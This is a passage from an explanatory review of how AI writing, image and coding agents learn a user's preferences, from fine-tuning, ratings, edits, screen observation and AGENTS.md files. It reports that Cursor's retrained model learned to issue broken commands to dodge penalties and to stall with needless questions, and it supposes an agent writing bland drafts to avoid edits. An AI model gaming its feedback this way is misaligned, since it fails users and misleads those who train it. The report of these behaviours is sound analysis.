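General readers also agreed very little with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.10 on style and 0.08 on quality for the prompted models, while the experts scored 0.58 and 0.41. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion study of the same experts and 131 lay readers, analysed the reasons people gave for their choices. Lay readers often mentioned that a passage was easy to follow or moved them, whereas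 experts wrote about narrative voice, a character's inner life, imagery and syntax. Mara's subscribers might likewise enjoy a draft that she would not want to publish under her name.

### What the complete works conveyed

The prompted models had 20 excerpts and a written description of the style, but still lost clearly among expert readers. The complete works evidently conveyed something that the excerpts and description did not, as one would expect from the articulability gap. But fine-tuning also removed the models' own mannerisms. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones.

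These mannerisms had hurt the prompted models. Experts chose a passage less often when Pangram rated it as more likely to be machine-written. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that clichés accounted for 16.4% of this effect before fine-tuning and 1.3% afterwards, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A model trained on another good novelist's books would probably lose its clichés too. The experiment didn't compare such a model with the author's own, so it couldn't directly show how much the author's particular books contributed. The style results indirectly suggest that they contributed a good deal, since the fine-tuned models beat human imitators on style even though the imitators' passages had no machine mannerisms either. But the comparison was uneven because the writers' instructions included 20 excerpts, while the model trained on every book. The model may also have trained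 on neighboring scenes with the same characters, since the researchers held out only the target passage.

Readers chose the fine-tuned model's passage more than half the time on style for 29 of the 30 authors, and on quality for 28. Imitations were no better for authors with more published text. However, each author's result comes from comparing one AI passage with three human ones, so chance could hide a modest effect of the amount of text.

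All the authors had also written a great deal. Fine-tuning cost $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words). Adding $3 to generate 100,000 words brought the total to between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. Even the lowest total therefore covers about $22 of training, or some 900,000 tokens including the descriptions. At 900 words a week, Mara publishes about 47,000 words a year. The experiment suggests that a second million tokens adds little, but it doesn't show that one or two years of newsletters would be enough. DITTO worked with seven texts, and Mara's archive is larger than that but smaller than a shelf of novels.

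Most users have no archive. For those who do, it may reflect an older taste, or an editor's as well as their own, and it omits whatever they threw away. The authors in this experiment were also not asked for their opinion, so we don't know whether Margaret Atwood would have accepted a passage that readers thought sounded like her. The prompted models date from 2024, so the gap between prompting and fine-tuning may be smaller now.

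Authors have sued AI companies over training on their books, and Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fair use under US copyright law should not cover a model trained on one author's works to imitate that author.

### Teaching an image model by choosing pictures

Most people can pick out pictures they like, even if they have never written a novel, and the image generator Midjourney learns a user's taste from such choices. Midjourney's *Personalization (--p)*, the announcement of the first version, explains that every prompt leaves a lot "unspoken" and that the model normally fills the gaps with the combined preferences of its community. Personalization fills them with the user's own preferences instead. The user picks one image from each of a series of pairs, or marks images she likes in a public gallery. After about 200 choices, she can add "--p" to a prompt and set the strength of the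 effect from 0 to 1,000. If Mara then asks for a picture of a telescope for the top of her newsletter, the image should look more like the pictures she tends to choose.

The announcement doesn't describe the calculation, but the theory of choice explains why it needs so many examples. If Mara prefers a blue watercolor of a fox to a glossy orange picture of a car, the reason could be the color, the medium or the fox. Over many pairs, the accidental differences vary while her preferences recur. Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards* later reduced the minimum to 40 ratings. The company says a profile is fairly stable by 200 ratings and still improves with 2,000. Users can keep several profiles, so Mara could have a separate one for obituaries. A newer version, described in Midjourney's *Personalization and Web Updates*, lets people click on images in a scrolling list, partly because choosing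 between two at a time made some of them anxious.

Users can also supply their own pictures. Designers often begin a project with a mood board, a collection of images that suggests the look they want. Midjourney can derive a style from such a collection, which its *Moodboards* recommends for a broad aesthetic. For a more specific look, the user attaches one or more images to a prompt as a style reference. According to Midjourney's *Style Reference*, the model then copies features such as colors, medium, textures and lighting, but not objects or people. The user adds pictures of things or characters to a separate part of the prompt, so she indicates roughly which part of a picture she means by where she puts it. With a style reference, the text needs to describe only the content, so "detailed portrait of a dog" works better than "the look of this image but a dog".

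Not all of these settings carry over to a new model. Midjourney also offers numbered codes for ready-made styles, and some older codes produce a different look in newer versions unless the user selects the earlier system. At least one personal profile does carry over, as Midjourney's *Using the Website* lists the main version 7 profile as compatible with version 8.2.

Mara could instead steer the model by naming traits, such as "ink drawing, muted blue, plenty of empty space". She would have to know the right words, but she could change one trait at a time and learn what each one does. Choosing pictures takes no vocabulary and can capture a look that has no name, but it doesn't give her a list of traits to read or correct. If her pictures keep coming out too dark, she can't delete "dark" from her profile, so she has to rate more pictures, weaken the whole effect or ask for more light in the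 prompt.

### Which shared feature did the user mean?

When a model imitates a novelist, it should reproduce nearly everything the books have in common. Mara usually wants only some of what her pictures have in common, and the collection alone may not show which part. Suppose she uploads five pictures, all blue, all hand-drawn and each showing a single object. She may require any one of these features, any two or all three, which makes seven possible readings. Pictures that differ in the right way can settle the matter:

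| What Mara does next | What the model can conclude | Readings left |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a blue drawing of a crowd | The picture must show a single object | 4 |
| Accepts an orange drawing of a single object | The picture doesn't have to be blue | 2 |
| Rejects an orange photograph of a single object | The picture must also be hand-drawn | 1 |

Rejected pictures are most useful when they resemble the accepted ones in all but one respect. If Mara knew what she was responding to, a label such as "hand-drawn, one object, any color" would have settled the question in one step. If she rejected the crowd only because one face in it looked like the retired astronomer, she could tell the model so by giving a short reason. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked their readers to write two or three sentences about each choice partly because a choice alone doesn't show why someone made it.

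Repetition within a collection is also evidence of what a user likes. If one in five hand-drawn pictures is blue and Mara picked five without regard to color, all five would be blue only about once in 3,000 times. But if she took all five from one illustrator who works mostly in blue, she may not care about the color. Collections of novels can have the same problem. For authors who don't write in English, such as Han Kang, Chakrabarty and colleagues used a single translator's versions, so the model learned the translator's habits along with the author's.

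In *ToMigo*, Hegemann, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied what people mean by their reference images. They asked 100 people to imagine commissioning a birthday invitation. Each person uploaded three pictures and explained how a designer should use them. The answers ranged from the single word "colors" to whole paragraphs. The team analysed 50 sets in detail and distinguished ten kinds of intention, from colors, lettering and textures to mood, story and the purpose of the design.

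Some people repeated what they wanted, for example by choosing three pictures with balloons. Others chose each picture for a different purpose, and might include one sample of lettering among several photographs. A system that looked only for shared features would find the balloons but miss the lettering. Labels were sometimes ambiguous too, since "brightness" meant strong color to one person and lightness to another.

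Labels for separate features can also make ratings more informative. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers compared the work of four image generators on nine criteria, including typography, color harmony and mood. Zhu and colleagues argue that a single overall verdict hides when one design has the right layout but the wrong colors and another has the reverse. The designers agreed only moderately, and about twice as strongly on typography and spatial accuracy as on color harmony. A general model may therefore be better at predicting which lettering Mara finds readable than which colors she likes. The designers judged each criterion on a different set of designs, so the data can't show how often one person's verdicts on the same design conflict.

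### Tools that let people point at part of a picture

Three research tools let users specify what they mean by a reference instead of leaving the model to infer it. In the first, *BRICKIFY* (Shi, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), a designer selects an element of a picture, such as one pumpkin, a color or a drawing style, and turns it into a token on the screen. She can move, resize, group and reuse tokens, and attach a color to one object or to the whole image.

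Shi and colleagues gave 12 experienced designers a target image and asked them to describe it, once with tokens and once in typed text that could refer to the reference images by name. The designers then revised each description to fit an altered target. Three people with experience of image generators rated how clear the descriptions were. The tool generated no images in this test.

| Result | Typed text | Tokens |
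|---|---|---|
| First description, simple image | 324 seconds | 474 seconds |
| First description, complex image | 444 seconds | 465 seconds |
| Revision, simple image | 121 seconds | 99 seconds |
| Revision, complex image | 309 seconds | 181 seconds |

Only the difference in revising complex images was statistically significant. Both methods covered the elements of the target about equally well, but the raters found the token descriptions clearer about size, position, color and style. Eleven of the 12 designers preferred tokens. The designers had the target in front of them, so the test measured how well they could describe a known picture. It did not test whether the tool could help them convey a taste.

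In a second task, the same designers used the tool to illustrate a children's story about an owl. Only half rated the results as worth the effort. The image model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, often left out characters when a scene had more than three. Designers also found typed prompts quicker when they didn't yet know what they wanted.

ToMigo, a tool by Hegemann and colleagues, instead shows users how it has interpreted their reference pictures. A language model lists the design decisions it finds in each picture, then combines them with the user's written brief into a single concept. The model must use at least one feature from every picture and cite evidence for its choices. Users can edit, delete or lock each decision and see how it supports the others. If Mara found "blue palette" on the list, she could delete it before the tool drew anything.

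In the first study, participants wrote a brief for each design idea and uploaded four to six pictures. They also listed the features they wanted, but the system did not see these lists. Across 280 ideas, they rated ToMigo's interpretations 4.22 out of 5 on average. But using the interpretations did not improve the ratings of the designs, which scored 3.98 with them and 4.02 without them. Of the listed features, 16% were unrelated to the brief, contradicted it or were only weakly implied by it, which suggests that participants formed some of their wishes after writing their briefs.

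The second study tested whether letting people correct the interpretation helps. Hegemann and colleagues recruited 32 participants, who brought their own design projects and reference images, and excluded one for giving contradictory answers. Each participant worked for up to 15 minutes with either ToMigo or a similar-looking chat tool based on GPT-4.1. ToMigo users agreed more strongly that the system helped them work out how to get the best possible design (3.88 on average, compared with 3.07). The two groups did not differ significantly on the questionnaire's other scales, including those about forming and expressing intentions. In interviews, some people said that the list let them check whether the AI had understood them, but two found the number of items overwhelming.

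The third tool, *IdeaBlocks* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026), is meant for people who are still exploring. A user picks a property such as image style, names a direction such as "watercolor" and sets how far the suggestions may stray from it. The system offers four suggestions, and she can delete those she dislikes and ask for others closer to or further from the ones she keeps, so her rejections help steer the search.

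Choi and colleagues had 12 people, nearly all trained in design, spend 20 minutes using IdeaBlocks and 20 minutes using a version with typed prompts and access to ChatGPT. Participants generated an average of 123 images with IdeaBlocks and 58 with the other version. The two most dissimilar images in a session were also 12.5% further apart with IdeaBlocks, but a larger set tends to contain a more extreme pair even if its images are no more varied overall. Participants' satisfaction with the creativity of the results did not differ significantly between the two versions.

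Six designers then used IdeaBlocks for about 50 minutes a day over three days. They copied visual choices, such as a style or a color palette, unchanged 35 times and adapted them to the new project 9 times. They copied content choices, such as characters and poses, unchanged 18 times and adapted them 17 times. One designer compared saved styles to the color swatches in ordinary design software. Mara could probably save one drawing style and reuse it for every issue, but the subject of each picture would have to come from that week's news.

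No trial of these three tools lasted longer than three days, so the trials are better evidence of how easy the tools are to use than of whether the results would still suit the designers a month later. The tasks also ended before anyone had to publish a picture. A designer preparing a picture for print would probably have corrected it first, and her corrections would have been further evidence of what she wanted.

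## Trials of learning from edits, corrections and observed behaviour

Mara corrects every draft before it goes out, so her edits take no extra effort. Each edit gives the agent two versions of the same passage, one she rejected and one she accepted. DITTO had to generate its own drafts to treat as worse than a user's finished work, but an edit already includes the rejected draft. Because both versions cover the same story, the difference between them is easier to interpret.

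In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a learning problem called PRELUDE. In each round, the user supplies some material, the agent guesses her preference from past rounds and writes a draft, and she edits it. The agent's goal is to keep the total amount of editing over T rounds small:

total edit cost = Δ(y₁, y₁′) + Δ(y₂, y₂′) + … + Δ(y_T, y_T′)

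Here y₁ is the first draft, y₁′ is the user's edited version, and Δ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. If Mara changes "a groundbreaking new study" to "a small study", the distance is 2, counting each word as one token. If she leaves a draft unchanged, it adds 0 to the total.

### From an edit to a stored preference

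CIPHER, the algorithm that Gao and colleagues propose for this problem, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and records what it learns in words. Each round has five steps:

1. The system converts the new material into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and finds the past material with the most similar vectors.
2. It retrieves the preferences stored with that material. If there are several, a language model combines them into one description.
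3. The agent writes a draft with this description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the draft, and the system measures the edit distance.
5. If the distance exceeds a threshold, a language model describes the preference that best explains the edit. Otherwise, the system keeps the description it used for the draft. Either way, it stores the description with the vector from step 1.

Suppose no preferences are stored yet, and the agent begins an item with "In a groundbreaking study, scientists have restored hearing in mice, bringing hope to millions." Mara changes this to "Twelve deaf mice can hear again. Nobody has tried it on people." The model infers the preference "short, dry sentences; say when a result applies only to animals", and the system stores it with the mouse study.

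The next item is a botanist's obituary. The system applies its only stored preference, so the agent writes, "She named eleven orchids and killed at least two." Mara changes the ending to "and taught for forty years". The system stores "respectful, no jokes" with the obituary.

Then a study of rats arrives, and its vector is closest to the mouse study's. If the system retrieves only one preference, the agent writes a dry item. If it retrieves up to five, it gets both, and the model has to combine them. It should keep jokes out of obituaries, but it could wrongly ban them everywhere. If Mara changes only a word or two of the new draft, the system stores the combined description with the rat study, as though she had confirmed it.

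### Results with a simulated editor

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarizing documents and on writing emails from notes, for 200 rounds each. GPT-4 played the user and was assigned a different preference for each kind of document. For example, summaries of Wikipedia pages had to be brief and use bullet points, while summaries of news articles had to suit young children. The agent didn't know which kind of document it had. GPT-4 first checked whether a draft satisfied the preference, and edited it only if it didn't. Without this check, it edited every draft, including satisfactory ones.

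The table gives the average edit distance per draft, using the best version of each method for each task.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 241 | 156 |
| One general preference, updated after every edit | 290 | 134 |
| The five most relevant past edits in the prompt | 193 | 155 |
| CIPHER | 165 | 42 |
| The true preference in the prompt | 33 | 9 |

CIPHER reduced editing by just under a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. A single general preference made summaries worse than no learning, probably because a style that suits one kind of document is wrong for the others.

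The descriptions were often inaccurate. Depending on the version of CIPHER, they were closer to the correct assigned preference than to any other for 48 to 57% of summaries (20% by guessing) and 36 to 49% of emails (25% by guessing). The version whose emails needed the least editing had the least accurate descriptions of email preferences. A description can evidently help without being right, so Mara has reason to read what the system has stored even when the drafts are improving.

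In a small check with people, seven evaluators who were not applying their own taste compared 15 pairs of summaries. In 11 pairs, the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one based on past edits. Three people also edited summaries to fit an assigned preference rather than their own. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those from an agent that knew the true preference.

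### Edits that reveal no preference

PRELUDE assumes that every edit reflects a preference. But if Mara changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday", she is only fixing a fact. The email assistant in *DoubleAgents* (2025) therefore has instructions to learn from changes in format and style and to ignore changes in content, such as dates.

Real edits often add facts that the model could not have known. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined clinicians' edits to notes that a commercial AI product had drafted from their conversations with patients. The data covered 30,000 encounters in more than 50 specialties. The researchers estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. For instance, a clinician might add a recent lab result, and a model trained on that edit could learn to invent lab results.

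To test this risk, Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 simulate edits to hospital summaries, using clinicians' own summaries as a guide. Training on all the edits made small models write more like clinicians but also add more unsupported content. When the researchers removed unsupported edits and those that reflected one clinician's habits before training, the models kept much of the improvement and stayed largely faithful to the records. Mara's agent would need a different filter, because it is supposed to learn her habits. It would also have to separate changes made for different reasons, since her edit to the mouse story both altered the tone and added a caveat.

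A user may accept a draft that still falls short of what she would have written herself. In Baumler and colleagues' study of wedding vows and apologies, editing moved AI drafts closer to the editor's own style than to other people's, so the edits carried personal information. But the edited texts resembled other people's edited texts more than they resembled the same person's unaided writing. An agent that treats every accepted draft as ideal will therefore learn partly its own style and partly the user's.

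The absence of an edit is even harder to interpret. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers asked writers to edit an AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Edits were so much rarer and smaller than expected that the researchers analyzed only whether a writer had made any. CIPHER nevertheless counts an unedited draft as confirmation, even if Mara was too tired or rushed to change it. Some agents go further and store a general rule after a user accepts a single proposal.

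Companies can average out some of this noise by pooling many users' reactions. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model on users' responses and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's post, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the model also learned to issue broken commands to avoid penalties, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. This training improves one shared model rather than fitting it to each user, but a personal agent could go wrong in a similar way. If its only goal were to minimize Mara's edits, it might produce bland items that give her nothing to correct.

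### Preferences stored as numbers

CIPHER can store only what a model puts into words. Two methods from 2026 store some or all of what they learn as vectors.

The first, VARS, keeps the preferences in words but uses vectors to learn which ones matter to each user. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) describe a small model that turns conversations into cards, each with a condition and an action, such as "solving algebra" and "show each step". Some cards apply to everything and always go into the prompt. For each request, the system scores the others and adds the highest-scoring ones:

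score of a card = relevance to the request + u · v

Here v is the card's vector and u is the user's. The product u · v is larger the more closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The user's vector combines a long-term part that carries over between sessions and a short-term part that starts from zero each session. After each reply, the system looks for words such as "thanks" or "redo" in the user's next message. Positive feedback moves the user's vector toward the cards the system just used, and negative feedback moves it away. If Mara keeps writing "redo" after headlines with puns, the card that asks for puns will gradually rank lower.

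Hao and colleagues tested VARS with 60 simulated users, each of whom had 60 mathematics and coding sessions. The VARS agent completed 55.2% of tasks, compared with 54.4% for an agent that wrote itself a summary after each session and 54.3% for one with no memory. Giving the agent every stored preference reduced success to 50.9%. The difference in success between VARS and written summaries was not statistically significant, but users wrote 7% less with VARS, and fewer conversations ran out of turns (26.4% instead of 28.8%).

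The second method, UPSHIFT, stores no words at all. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, work with hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside each layer of a model. In each past session, they take the average hidden state of the model's first reply (h_before) and of a later reply, written after feedback such as "make it shorter" (h_after). They then average the differences over all of the user's sessions and add the result, multiplied by a strength α, to the hidden states as the model answers a new request:

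v = average of (h_after − h_before)

new hidden state = hidden state + α · v

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. Mara's feedback changes them by (0.4, 0.9) one week and (0.5, −0.8) the next, for an average of (0.45, 0.05). The first number rises by a similar amount both weeks, so that change probably reflects what she generally wants. The changes to the second number depended on each week's topic and nearly cancel out.

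Wang and colleagues based 40 simulated users on public LinkedIn profiles and collected 60 conversations with each. An AI judge with access to the user's profile then compared answers on new topics. The smaller of two models rose from 1,364 to 1,605 on the Elo scale used in chess, a gap that corresponds to winning about four comparisons in five. The larger model improved by a similar amount.

However, much of this gain may not have come from personalisation. In a check on five users, steering with the user's own vector beat steering with other people's vectors by only 32 to 105 points, compared with about 240 points over no steering. These ratings come from different sets of comparisons, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that other users' vectors also helped. The profiles described careers rather than tastes, so the AI models had to guess what each person would like.

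A vector can capture a preference that nobody has put into words, and it takes up no room in the prompt. But Mara can't read it or delete a mistake from it, and the same was true of her Midjourney profile. With VARS, she could delete a card but could not see why the system favored another. A single UPSHIFT vector also has little capacity for conditional preferences, such as a dry tone everywhere except in obituaries. It requires access to the model's internals and may have to be recalculated when the model is updated, whereas the sentence "No jokes in obituaries" would work with any model.

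Users may also want to decide what deserves to be stored. In *Promptile*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine experienced ChatGPT users and examined 1,445 of their past prompts. Participants said a past request counts as a preference only if it consistently produces good results. The resulting tool extracts such requests as pieces of text users can inspect, edit and recombine.

### How far to trust a simulated user

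Simulated users made the main tests of CIPHER, VARS and UPSHIFT possible. Researchers can run every method on the same material for hundreds of rounds and compare the inferred preference with the assigned one, which they could not do with a human user such as Mara. But the simulated user in the CIPHER tests, GPT-4, checked every draft against a fixed preference, without the fatigue or changes of mind that a person might have.

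People behave less predictably than simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative. They gave more information at the start, objected less when something went wrong, and often rated the agent more generously. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate on online-shopping tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Compared with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

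An AI judge such as the one used for UPSHIFT can add another error. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), feedback led a model to make more improvements in content relative to style, but an AI judge missed this and favored stylistic changes. CIPHER's 73% is therefore good evidence that the method can recover a consistent preference, but it only weakly indicates how much editing the method would save Mara.

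### Learning by watching

An agent that sees only edits misses much of what an editor does. Mara may reread one paragraph five times, or look up a sponsor's name before approving an item. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues built a system that learns from such activity (*Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, 2025). Their general user model is a set of plain-language statements about a person, each with a confidence rating.

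When the user types or clicks, one model describes what changed on the screen. A privacy check then tries to block anything she would not want recorded, such as a bank password. Next, a language model explains what the activity suggests about her, turns this into a statement, and rates its confidence in it from 1 to 10. It also rates how quickly the statement will go out of date.

The system then searches for earlier statements on the same subject and revises them using the new evidence. In one example, it had recorded with a confidence of 6 that the user looked at ice cream recipes while writing. It then detected the user sending recipes to a colleague during a meeting, also rated 6, and concluded with a confidence of 10 that the user was "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes". Contradictory evidence can lower a statement's rating. The system keeps statements whose rating falls to zero,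 but searches no longer return them by default.

Shaikh and colleagues first built such models from the last 200 emails of 18 people. The participants judged 76% of the sampled statements correct, including all of those with the highest confidence. Simpler versions of the system, which could not search for or revise earlier statements, were about as accurate, but the full system's confidence ratings were closer to the participants' judgements. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), was 0.17, compared with 0.36 for a version that could revise statements but not search for them. Lower is better, and a confidence of 0.5 for every statement would score 0.25.

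Five other people then let the system observe their screens for five days, and from the second day an assistant built on it made suggestions. This time 79% of the statements were correct, but the Brier score was 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would score. Most of the error came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much. Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions as strong or excellent, and two of the five wanted to keep using the assistant. For someone who enjoyed planning trips, it offered ideas for a honeymoon without planning the whole trip.

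Learning from everything on a screen has risks. One user model inferred a recipient's interests from a phishing email. In the email study, participants flagged seven of 180 statements as privacy violations. The five people in the longer trial all knew the researchers, directly or through acquaintances, and one would never have installed the system otherwise.

A record of what Mara does may not show why she does it. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly grouped observations from different days and had a model infer the motives behind them. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated these inferences much deeper than the statements in a general user model (1.17 against −0.37), but somewhat less accurate (1.30 against 1.72). In a further trial, 12 people let an agent observe their computer use for at least four days. They judged actions based on inferred motives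 to be just as useful immediately as other proposed actions, and better at serving their underlying needs.

An agent can also learn when to help by watching its user. In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) had ten people use Coco, a desktop assistant that builds on general user models, for a week of ordinary work. Coco learned from the offers they welcomed or dismissed, and from requests they made when it had stayed silent. It also looked for signs that someone had been stuck, then used these cases to rewrite its own instructions. The researchers measured its timing with an F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if users welcome most offers and the assistant misses few needs. The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week.

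This is the most direct evidence here that an agent can adapt to real people during their own work. But everyone used the version that learned, so part of the rise could come from people getting used to Coco. Shao and colleagues also note that they may have undercounted missed needs, because people don't always ask for help when they want it.

The participants' screens stayed private, but one of the researchers used Coco for a week and examined what it had learned. By the second day, it offered help whenever "TODO" appeared in a document. By the fifth, it offered help when the researcher was filling in a "TODO", but not when they were scrolling through to check the document. By the seventh, it had also learned not to offer help when they were adding material they had already verified. Coco stored these rules as text, and a user who noticed the same habits could have written them down on the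 first day.

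## Field studies and trials of written instruction files for coding agents

Many programmers already write such rules for their agents in an instruction file kept in the repository, the folder that holds a project's code and history. AGENTS.md is an open format for these files, while Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md and GitHub Copilot uses copilot-instructions.md. Researchers can study these files on a large scale because many repositories are public.

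### What the files contain

Suppose a developer maintains the small program that turns Mara's drafts into an email and a web page. The instruction file might read:

This program turns the weekly draft into an email and a web page. The code for the email is in mail/, and the code for the page is in site/.

- Run the quick tests with "pytest tests/quick". The full tests take 20 minutes.
- Install packages with uv, not pip.
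- Name each function after what it returns.
- Add a line to CHANGES.txt for every change that readers would notice.
- Keep the finished email under 100 KB.
- Never write subscribers' addresses to a log file.
```

Large projects can have several instruction files. As McMillan (2026) explains in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, Claude Code reads the main CLAUDE.md when a session starts and a subfolder's CLAUDE.md when it works in that subfolder. One file can also import another, so a project can keep a single set of rules for different agents. The format includes no way to check whether the agent followed the instructions.

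For *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories. The typical file had between 336 and 535 words, depending on the agent, and grew through frequent small additions. Most covered how to work on the code, and few mentioned security or speed:

| Type of content | Share of files | Example from the invented file |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% | The command for the quick tests |
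| Implementation details | 70.8% | The rule about function names |
| Architecture | 68.1% | What the two folders contain |
| Security | 14.8% | The rule about subscribers' addresses |
| Performance | 14.5% | The size limit for the email |

In a larger count from October 2026, Zarzycki's *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in 26.3% of 22,854 popular and active repositories, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular. The median length was 818 words. On average, 53% of a project's statements were rules, 30% were descriptions and the rest were references such as commands. About half of the projects with files told agents to verify their work before calling it finished. Language models classified the statements, and they agreed with a human reviewer far more often on what counts as a rule (82 to 83%) than on a statement's subject (43 to 50%).

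Projects gave no reason for 74% of their instructions, so an agent has to guess where a rule stops applying. Many rules probably began as corrections. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites a finding that 78% of developers had changed their rules to correct an AI's errors, most often by adding a prohibition.

### Effects on success and cost

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files help agents complete real programming tasks. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench, an established benchmark built from problems reported in popular Python projects. None of these projects had an instruction file, so each agent generated one with the command its maker recommends. The researchers also built 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had supplied their own files.

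For each task, they restored the project to its state before the developers made the change, gave the agent a description of the problem and ran tests on its solution. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) with two GPT models, and Qwen Code with a smaller open model. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over the four models.

| Tasks | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
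|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 48.8% | 48.3% | none available |
| New tasks | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither the developers' files nor the generated ones made a statistically significant difference compared with no file, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Both kinds made the agents take more steps and raised the cost of running them by over 20% on average.

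The agents followed the instructions. They used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of that difference may come from the projects, since developers are more likely to mention uv if their project uses it. But on the same tasks, agents ran more tests, searched more files and used more project-specific tools when they had an instruction file. This extra work helps explain the cost.

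Descriptions of the project were less useful. Eight of the 12 developer-written files included an overview of the code, as did nearly all the files that three of the four models generated. Gloaguen and colleagues counted how many steps an agent took before it opened a file that the developers' solution had changed. Instruction files did not meaningfully reduce this number. One model took longer because it searched for the instruction file and reread it, although the text was already in its context.

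An overview may add little because the agent can read the same information elsewhere in the project. When the researchers deleted all other documentation, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average. They recommend that developers include only what the agent needs and can't find in the documentation, such as unusual conventions. Mara, for example, would leave out a description of the newsletter if the agent can read the back issues, but would include the battery sponsor.

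### Faster runs on small changes

A paired study from January 2026 found a more favorable result on speed. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Codex on 124 small changes from ten repositories, once with and once without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, median run time fell 28.6%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and median output tokens fell 16.6%. Both differences were statistically significant.

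This doesn't directly contradict the higher costs in the other study, because output is only a small part of what an agent processes and the total number of tokens did not change significantly. Lulla and colleagues also chose files that covered conventions, project structure and a project description, and changes of no more than 100 lines. Knowing where to look may save a larger share of the work on such small tasks, but this is a guess, because they did not analyse what the agent did during its runs.

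The researchers also did not test whether the code was correct. They inspected the output for 50 tasks and found real attempts rather than empty or random changes, but an agent can also finish sooner by skipping a necessary check. The study therefore shows that Codex worked faster with these files, but not whether it did the work equally well.

### Tasks that failed for lack of skill

A file might also fail to help because the agent ignores text that is always in its context. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) compared three conditions: no file, the whole file always in context, and notes on different topics that the agent could open as needed. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, each task three times per condition.

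| Condition | Claude Code, attempts passed | Codex, attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file always in context | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Notes on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

For Claude Code, the difference was only one extra success in 45 attempts, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri estimates that a trial of this size would detect even a 30-point difference only 57% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take at least 120 tasks. For two of the three projects, the notes were at least ten times as long as the file, so that comparison changed both the content and how the agent received it.

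Khatri's examination of solutions that failed only a few tests is more informative. In one task, a program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent's solution waited for a request to fail and then tried again. In another, the agent had learned the relevant rule from the code but applied it incorrectly. Khatri concluded that the agents lacked skill in designing and connecting the parts of a solution, and that the project's instruction file could not have supplied that skill.

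To check this, Khatri reran these two tasks with both agents. Neither the file nor the notes turned a failing task into a passing one. On the login task, Claude Code passed two of three attempts with no file, one with the whole file and none with the notes, though three attempts are too few to show that the extra text did harm.

Skill and knowledge are less distinct than this conclusion suggests. An instruction such as "Renew the token before it expires" might have prevented the first failure, but a developer would be unlikely to write it before the problem arose. Khatri does not settle whether task-specific notes would help. Mara's file could likewise supply a fact, such as the sponsor's name, more easily than the ability to write a good dry joke.

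The files did seem to change how Claude Code worked on one project, whose AGENTS.md warned that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. Without the file, the agent ran all the tests an average of 3.67 times per attempt. This fell to 2.44 with the file and 1.67 with notes on demand. Average run time fell by about a quarter. The finding comes from only a few tasks and was not statistically significant, but the warning is a plausible explanation because the agent could otherwise learn how long the tests took only by waiting for them.

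### Which categories of instruction help

In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) tested five categories of instructions: an overview, descriptions of functions, implementation details, testing, and steps for rebuilding the program. For each of the 31 possible combinations, an agent studied a small Python library and wrote an instruction file covering those categories. An agent using the same model then had to rebuild the library with only that file to guide it.

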